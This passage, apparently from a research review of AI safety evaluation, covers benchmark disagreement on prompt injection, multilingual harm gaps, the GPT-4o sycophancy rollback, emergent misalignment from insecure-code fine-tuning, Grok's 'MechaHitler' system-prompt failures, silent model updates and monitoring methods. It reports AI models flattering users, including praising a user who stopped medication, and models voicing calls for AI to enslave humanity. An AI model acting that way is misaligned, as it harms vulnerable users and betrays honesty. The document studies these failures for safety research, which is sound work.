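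Rankings for different hazards need not agree, so this result mainly shows that a good score on one hazard cannot replace a test of another. Disagreement between tests of the same hazard is more worrying. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. A developer that ran only InjecAgent would mark prompt injection as covered and conclude that its agent was safe.

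A 100% success rate could also result from a fault in the test. The researchers think the vulnerability is real, because models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel. But a fault shared by those settings could produce the same pattern. InjecAgent adds little to the overall ranking, since 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored zero on it.

The matrix largely reflects the judgment of the first author, who assigned the initial codes. Three language models then looked for cells that needed another check. They suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but the researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates reliability because the models could see the existing codes.

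### Harms missed by English-only tests

A test can also be valid for some users and not for others. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), the independent researcher Madhava Gaikwad gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark. He then used machine translation to repeat the test in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

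Gaikwad excluded 25 copyright requests because the model could not write song lyrics in Yoruba well enough to infringe copyright. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe replies in 375 attempts, with between five and eight in each language. Most came from requests with added context, which drew unsafe replies 19% of the time, compared with 4% for standard requests.

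The experiment tested only one small model, and no native speaker checked the labels. Some of the 35 failures may be translation errors or mistakes by the labelling model. Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 for a difference this large if the true rates were equal, but that calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A few troublesome requests could therefore account for many of the failures. The result is reasonable evidence that an English test can miss failures in other languages, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

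In the coverage matrix, a reviewer could lower the validity score of a test that is valid for only some of a system's users. If 40% of a chatbot's users write in English and a self-harm test is valid only for them, its validity might be 0.4. A separate row for each language would show the gap more clearly. Adding more English questions would not close it. Gaikwad makes a similar point about automated red-teaming, which can search a fixed list of harms faster than people can but does not show when a harm is missing from the list.

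### What developers test and report

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies supplement public benchmarks with specialised tests, which are often confidential. Before releasing Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, Amazon tested whether the model could carry out a weapons-making process from start to finish, exploit realistic software flaws or conduct machine learning research on its own (Amazon, 2026). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a coding model for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and for misaligned tendencies. These tests address classes that had few or no questions in the six public benchmarks.

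Even extensive private testing may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's weapons tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, were inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous weapons capabilities.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, scored 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. It scored them on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, hateful or violent content, and environmental costs. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation of the subject, to 3, for enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations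 averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias. They included developers' reports regardless of content and gave them a zero for each missing subject. Even without the comparison, the 0.77 means that the typical entry was a vague mention or nothing.

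Reuel and colleagues also found that several companies now report less than they used to, especially on environmental costs and bias. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models but only vague mentions of bias for its most recent release in the study. The trend across all companies is less clear. The average score was 0.69 in early 2024 and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third quarter, when the sample included only 11 models.

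The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or meet a legal requirement. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. This suggests some blank rows are deliberate, although ten interviews cannot show how many.

The study scored reporting and did not judge whether the tests were sound. It also left out weapons and other catastrophic risks, on which companies may report more. A narrower review, *Position* (2026), looked at public documentation for 14 popular image and video generators and found dedicated sections on child sexual abuse material only for OpenAI's Sora models. The paper cautions that other companies may have safeguards they do not describe.

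### Estimating the classes nobody has seen

A coverage matrix can include only hazards that someone has named, but it is possible to estimate how often unnamed ones will turn up. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied a method for this from ecology to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal caught in a forest and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He hypothesised that rare species already in the sample provide information about those still missing.

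The Good–Turing estimate uses the species that appear exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of these and $n$ is the size of the sample, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species is approximately:

$$U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a company has sorted 200 incidents with its chatbot into hazard classes, and 12 of the incidents belong to classes seen only once. The chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is about 12/200, or 6%, because each of those 12 incidents, and none of the other 188, would have introduced a new class if it had come last.

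The company can therefore expect about 94% of further incidents to fall into known classes, but it may know a smaller share of the classes themselves. Suppose its 200 incidents fall into 30 classes, with 12 seen once and six seen twice. A common estimate in ecology adds $f_1^2 / (2f_2)$ unseen classes to the total, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of classes seen once and twice. That gives 12 more, for a total of 42, so the company has found only about 71% of them. The missing classes are rare, but one could be more severe than any on the list.

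The method can also help when testers have found no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than new behaviour in general. To use this bound, an AI developer would need to sort all of a model's behaviour into kinds, which is harder than recording which path an input takes through a program.

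Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing continued, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. These results support using the method for conventional software, where testers can generate millions of inputs. A company with 200 incidents has far less data, and its 6% estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

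The company's incidents are also unlikely to be a random sample. Gaikwad notes that public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they under-record harms to people those reporters do not reach. A rarely reported class of incident can still be common, and the formula cannot correct for missing reports.

The estimate also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the previous ones, which may not hold after the system changes. Suppose all 200 incidents involve a chatbot that can only write text, and the company then lets it buy things for users. Unauthorised purchases were impossible before, so the old incidents contain no information about them. The formula still gives 6% on the day of the update, even if a third of the next incidents will involve purchases. Retraining can also change the mix without adding a tool, by making a very rare kind of answer common.

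The company could restart the count after every update, but it would then have much less data, and none on the day of the update. With five major updates a year, as for GPT-4o, 200 incidents would be split among six versions, an average of about 33 each, and one more class of incident seen only once would change the estimate by three percentage points.

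## How an update can worsen a hazard that no evaluation tracks

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a paper from the policy organisation The Future Society, describes an exchange reported by CNN. A user wrote about stopping their medication and going through a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them.

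OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching user feedback and other signals. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began returning users to an earlier snapshot. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault may have reached many people even though it lasted less than a week.

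### A release that passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model went through the company's usual review, including an A/B test with a small number of users.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
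|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |

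Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was a known hazard. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers. It released the update, largely because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. But OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates a stricter rule would have stopped.

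Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added as a reward signal in training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

### Which reforms followed

OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The company also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, so it promised to announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

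The clearest evidence of reform is in mental health, where OpenAI had built two evaluations by October 2025, one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with its replacement of 3 October. A score of 1 means no response broke the relevant policy.

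| Evaluation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The two new evaluations did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, so the company ran them on it afterwards. The August model did fairly well on self-harm intent, which OpenAI already tested at launch, but badly on both hazards it did not yet test. More than three months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI released another model with serious faults that its release tests did not measure.

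The low scores exaggerate how often the model failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. The improvement may also look larger than it was, because the company used the same descriptions of good and bad behaviour to train the new model and to grade it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a smaller gain from a separate comparison, in which clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That comparison used an older model as its baseline, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

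OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 350,000 people. An A/B test on a small group would include few of them, and their experience would barely affect the average rating. This supports OpenAI's decision to make both new evaluations standard.

The record on sycophancy is less detailed. In May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. By August, it was claiming that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so it was presumably measuring the trait. Outsiders cannot as easily tell whether a bad result would now stop a release, because a published score does not show what the company would have done with a worse one.

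### New reward signals and combined changes

OpenAI's early assessment was that the April changes, taken together, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody alters that signal. Suppose training scores each reply by adding a main score to a user-rating score multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w \cdot R_{\text{users}}$$

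Suppose a user asks for comments on a poor business plan. A frank reply gets a main score of 0.8 and a user score of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus $w$ times the user score. When $w$ is zero, the frank reply gets the higher total, 0.8 to 0.6. When $w$ is 0.5, the flattering reply does, 1.05 to 1.00, and training begins to favour flattery. The order switches when $w$ passes 0.4, although the frank reply still has the higher main score.

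Two changes that are harmless alone can have the same effect together. Suppose the developer sets $w$ at 0.3, which is too low to change the winner on its own, and also gives the model a memory. The memory lets the model tailor its compliments and adds 0.08 to a flattering reply's total.

| Change | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings only | 0.92 | 0.87 |
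| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The flattering reply beats the frank one only after both changes, so a developer that tests each change separately would miss the problem. It would need to test only the combination it releases, but that evaluation must check for flattery.

These numbers are invented, and real training is much more complicated. OpenAI's explanation is also tentative. It said that each change may have contributed and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this effect was broad. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, a stronger test of the cause.

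### Narrow training with broad effects

In both of these examples, the developer rewarded something close to the behaviour it got. Training can also alter behaviour that seems to have little to do with the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant provided insecure code without warning the user.

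The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's (2026) Japanese-language summary of the study. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or violent advice, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

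Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not arise in two control experiments, where the researchers trained models on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flaws in the code therefore do not explain the result by themselves, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. But Nature Asia reports that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

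In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing bad examples with good ones would prevent the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the questions from the earlier research, with and without a system prompt telling them to put their answers in a code template.

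| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with code template | GPT-4.1 with code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations could also make a model look safe on the usual questions while leaving it misaligned when the prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues found some of this misalignment even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

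They found a similar pattern with recipes. After training on a set in which 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" When the question mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, which is only about four of the 100 answers sampled per question. The code experiment is stronger evidence because it used several training runs for each mixture and found much larger differences.

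Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and note that mixing in good data still lowers the rate of bad behaviour. But a developer's update meant to repair a fault may pass the test that found the fault while leaving it in place for some users.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined how much the usual test misses. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which produced 104 models. They asked each one the eight questions from the original research, and also tested it on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. For each behaviour they calculated:

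$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of bad responses, and $\Delta$ is the increase in $r$ as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceived users in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 72.4% afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.31. The researchers left out items from the same subject area as the training data, so they did not count a model trained on bad medical advice as emergently misaligned just for giving more of it.

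Training on wrong maths answers raised deception by an average of 0.31 across the eight models, and training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18. But the models trained on these two datasets scored 0.00 on the original eight questions. A developer that used those questions to decide whether to release a model would have approved these models.

The single score still indicated the overall size of the change. Its correlation with the average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same ranking. But it was much less useful for identifying which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

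The average shift varied widely between models, from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral-3-14B had also become worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used language models to grade the answers. The rate of zero after training on insecure code also contrasts with the 20% Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so a developer cannot safely assume that a rate measured in one model applies to another.

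Harmless training data may sometimes produce the effect too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on people's aesthetic preferences and on crude preferences about excrement. After training on the aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers to the eight questions (5.88%) were misaligned. After training on the crude preferences, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were. These rates are low, and Gupta and colleagues also found that such rates can shift substantially when a different model grades the same answers.

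The evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread to other behaviour is strong for deliberately harmful data but weaker for the data companies normally use in updates. The GPT-4o case can be explained without such spread, since the new reward signal could favour flattery directly.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A smaller incident preceded Grok's failures in May and July 2025, which xAI traced to changes outside the model's weights. In February, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune reported that co-founder Igor Babuschkin told users the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the system prompt, and the company then removed the instruction.

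xAI's statement on the "white genocide" replies of May, which VentureBeat published, called the prompt change unauthorised but did not identify who had made it or explain how they had bypassed the company's review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

These measures did not prevent the failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A code update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added discarded lines to Grok's instructions. In a statement quoted by Engadget, xAI said it had traced the behaviour to three of these lines, which were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. Grok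 tended to answer hateful posts with hateful replies.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) had earlier pointed to a different change. Over the previous weekend, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed this instruction on 8 July. Grok's behaviour was at its worst that day, after both changes had been made, so the timing does not show which was responsible. xAI says it experimented with the instructions to find the cause, which makes its account more credible. But the two changes pushed Grok in a similar direction, and both may have contributed.

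Hate speech is a familiar hazard, and xAI said it tests Grok together with its system prompt before release. The July failure therefore came more from not applying the right tests to the change than from a gap in the list of hazards. A review of edits to the prompt is unlikely to catch lines that other software adds later. After the incident, xAI tested Grok on simulated versions of the posts and threads that had triggered the replies. Running the same test before the update would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

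### Counting risky updates

To estimate how common potentially risky updates are, The Future Society analysed 143 entries from the changelogs in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI describe changes to their products. The entries covered October 2023 to January 2025. Analysts sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk described in the EU AI Act and its code of practice.

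The analysts found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. The updates that could increase risk added features, improved capabilities or made a model available to more people. The Future Society's examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Neither 61.1% nor 4.8% of 143 entries is a whole number, so the analysts probably used a slightly different total.

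These figures classify potential effects and do not measure harm. Launching an iPhone app can raise the potential for harm by bringing in new users, even if the model's answers stay the same. To measure harm, the analysts would have needed to test the systems before and after each update, or count incidents among users. The 4.8% may also understate safety work, since a large update can include safety improvements without focusing on them.

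Changelogs also omit changes that companies choose not to announce. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the April GPT-4o update did not contain enough information. An analyst who had only those notes would have had little reason to think the update was riskier than any other small improvement to the model's personality. The Future Society proposes matching the depth of review to the type of update, but such a rule could have given this update a light review for the same reason.

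## Whether the system in service is the one that was evaluated

An evaluation tests one version of a system with particular settings. Its results support a claim about the system people use only if someone can match that system to the one tested. Suppose a school is considering a model whose developer reports that it gives harmful answers to 0.2% of questions about self-harm. The school needs to know which snapshot the developer tested, and whether students would receive that snapshot with the same system prompt, filters and content policy. Abraham and Bucknall call these links between the tested system and the one in use a chain of custody, a term used in criminal law for the record showing that an item in court is the one the police collected.

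### From a published score to a working system

Published results often do not identify which snapshot of a model was tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that sources refer to the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Only "gpt-4-0613" includes a date that identifies the snapshot. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

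Even when a report names the snapshot that was evaluated, users may receive a different one. Many APIs accept an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Customers could follow the changes in the company's release notes, but an app that called "deepseek-chat" would have received each new model without any change to its own code.

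The evaluated snapshot can also behave differently once a company deploys it. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4. Its competitor Groq offers the same model without disclosing the format. Someone who tests the model at one host can't assume that it will give all the same answers at the other.

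Regular users also form their own view of when to trust a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that after an unannounced change, users may keep relying on what they learned about an earlier version. It also warns that announcing every change would overload people, and proposes disclosing only changes that cross a threshold of importance. This would work for traits the developer measures, but a developer that doesn't measure how much its system flatters users could not tell whether an update had crossed the threshold for flattery.

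### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how well outsiders can follow changes to AI systems after release. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience but has no matching public disclosure. The scorecard covers nine developers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

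Developers face 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, the link between evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Hosts face four separate questions, including whether they disclose how they compress a model.

A single rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, recording more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where documents had changed or were insufficient, the rater used archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence received similar scores. This check probably caught some mistakes, but the co-author did not rescore the companies from scratch, so the study does not measure how often two raters would disagree.

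| What the rater looked for | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Version or date in the model's API name | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Documented way to select a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Evaluation that names a snapshot available in the API | 1 of 9, in part |
| Public way to match an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
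| Content policy tied to a particular snapshot | 0 of 9 |
| Name of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

The scores of zero are the most reliable results. When all companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched documentation, software references and archived pages for a counterexample and found only near misses.

Anthropic is the partial exception in identifying which snapshot it evaluated. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures do not describe the exact model customers use.

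The total scores are less informative. Developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The total includes points for things like how much notice a company gives before retiring a model, so a company could raise its score without making its evaluations any easier to match. Meta's API was also partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, so the scores hardly distinguish them.

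Outsiders could test the models, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive uses in terms that could cover it. Cohere, which did well on the scorecard, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. Anthropic enforced its ban on competing uses in July 2025 by withdrawing OpenAI's access to its API, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

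### GPT-5 under several names

OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. Its 40-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, including "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor might guess from the date that this was the evaluated version, but the card does not confirm this or specify which variant's scores would apply to it. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so the auditor also could not tell which revision of them applied during the tests.

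Safety results can differ greatly between versions of the same model. On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT did far worse than the October version that replaced it. Someone who knew only that a user had talked to "GPT-5" that autumn could not tell which result applied.

### Content hashes

A content hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. If even one bit of the file changes, the string almost certainly changes. A developer could publish the hash of the snapshot it evaluated, and a host could show the hash of the snapshot it runs. Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version later.

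The evaluator still has to trust that the host is running the file whose hash it displays. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce the need for this trust with secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that its operator cannot read or alter. The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the secure hardware, and an auditor loads the encrypted test.
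2. The hardware runs the test, then publishes a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, secure hardware checks that the model's hash matches the record. If it does not, the hardware refuses to run the model.

This would also prevent a company from deploying the wrong version by accident. But even with a small, compressed Llama model, the researchers' prototype was about 110 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor and cost about 48 times as much. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer secure graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

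A hash covers only the files that go into it, so if a company hashes only the weights, editing the system prompt doesn't change the hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by signing each output together with the hash of the weights and a fixed system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also includes the scoring rules, the software that runs the model and the security settings. An independent verifier compares the hashes with a public list of approved ones. This scheme suits a grant office that keeps its settings fixed, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that searches the web, since the pages it reads change constantly.

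A changed hash does not show whether the change matters. Correcting a typo in the system prompt produces a new hash, just as retraining the model does.

### Behavioural fingerprinting

With behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider can send the same prompts at different times and check whether the pattern of answers has changed, without the provider's cooperation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a cheap method that uses only the start of each answer.

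A language model writes by giving each possible next token a score. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, it should always choose the token with the highest score. But for some prompts two tokens have nearly equal scores, and tiny variations in the computation determine which one it chooses. A small change to the weights often separates the two scores enough that the model gives the same answer every time.

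B3IT sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. At every later check, it asks for three new answers per prompt and compares them with the record. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers. Even if the model has not changed, the three new answers may all agree by chance:

$$P(\text{three answers agree}) = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{4}$$

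Agreement on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a change. With an unchanged model, agreement on all five has a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. A customer who checked every hour would still see this eight or nine times a year, so it makes sense to wait for repeated results before raising an alarm.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. Its accuracy score was 0.90, meaning it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. For models altered by a single step of further training, the score was 0.87. These scores do not measure the false alarm rate, which depends on how large a difference the auditor requires before reporting a change. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

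Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched Together AI's public announcement that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two more may be connected with another announced replacement. The researchers did not identify a cause for the other five, so the study does not show that all eight were silent updates.

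*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that uses log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method scored 0.915 in controlled tests and would cost $0.14 a year. When the researchers asked some of the providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

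| | B3IT | Log probability tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score in controlled tests | 0.90 | 0.915 |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks | $2.20 | $0.14 |
| Endpoints where it could work | 78% of 131 tested | 23% of 710 tested |

The two accuracy scores come from different sets of altered models, so the small gap between them means little.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the change made the system less safe, and new hardware can alter the results just as new weights can. The methods can also miss changes that matter. For example, a filter that acts only on questions about self-harm would probably not change the answer to "x". Both papers cite the altered prompts behind Grok's failures as a reason for monitoring, but those prompts governed Grok's replies on X, so a monitor connected to xAI's API would probably not have detected them.

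A monitor that takes only a few samples at a time could easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Public disclosure and internal records

The scorecard measures public disclosure, so a company that scores zero for matching evaluations to API responses may still keep track of its own versions. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, would have been difficult without internal version records. But even accurate version records can fail to show what users experience. A register could have listed the correct version of Claude throughout the 2025 bugs.

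The scorecard also does not show that undisclosed changes were unsafe. Providers may change a system to save money, but also to block a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards). Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, but they did not test whether any particular update increased harm.

Other evidence suggests that public disclosure is weak more generally. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The areas with the least disclosure included how models are used after release and what impact they have. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less.

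Better matching of evaluations to deployed systems would let a customer or regulator apply an evaluation to the right system, but it would not supply an evaluation that was never done. A hash could have confirmed that users of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o received the model OpenAI had reviewed, but that model would still have flattered them.

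## What triggers a new evaluation under current AI rules and company policies

Even a developer with perfect version records has to decide which versions to evaluate again. Current rules and company policies set triggers based on six factors: training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), elapsed time, measured capability, intended purpose, access or tools, and incidents.

### Six kinds of trigger

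The invented homework assistant from the first section can be used to test each of these rules and policies. An update made its advice on extreme dieting much more harmful without worsening any of the company's test results.

| What the trigger watches | Example of a condition | Would it start a review of this update? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute has doubled | No, because this kind of retraining uses little |
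| Elapsed time | Six months have passed | Yes, but perhaps months after release |
| Measured capability | A dangerous-capability score has risen | No, because no score rose |
| Intended purpose | The assistant starts grading exams | No, because it still helps with homework |
| Access or tools | The assistant can now browse the web | No, because it gained no tools |
| Incidents | A student comes to serious harm | Yes, if someone links the harm to the assistant |

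Only elapsed time or an incident would trigger a review, normally after students had received the new version. The review must also test for the relevant harm. If the company reran its three evaluations after six months, it would get the same good results, because none of them covers dieting. Reviewers could learn which harm to look for from an incident report, but only after someone had suffered it.

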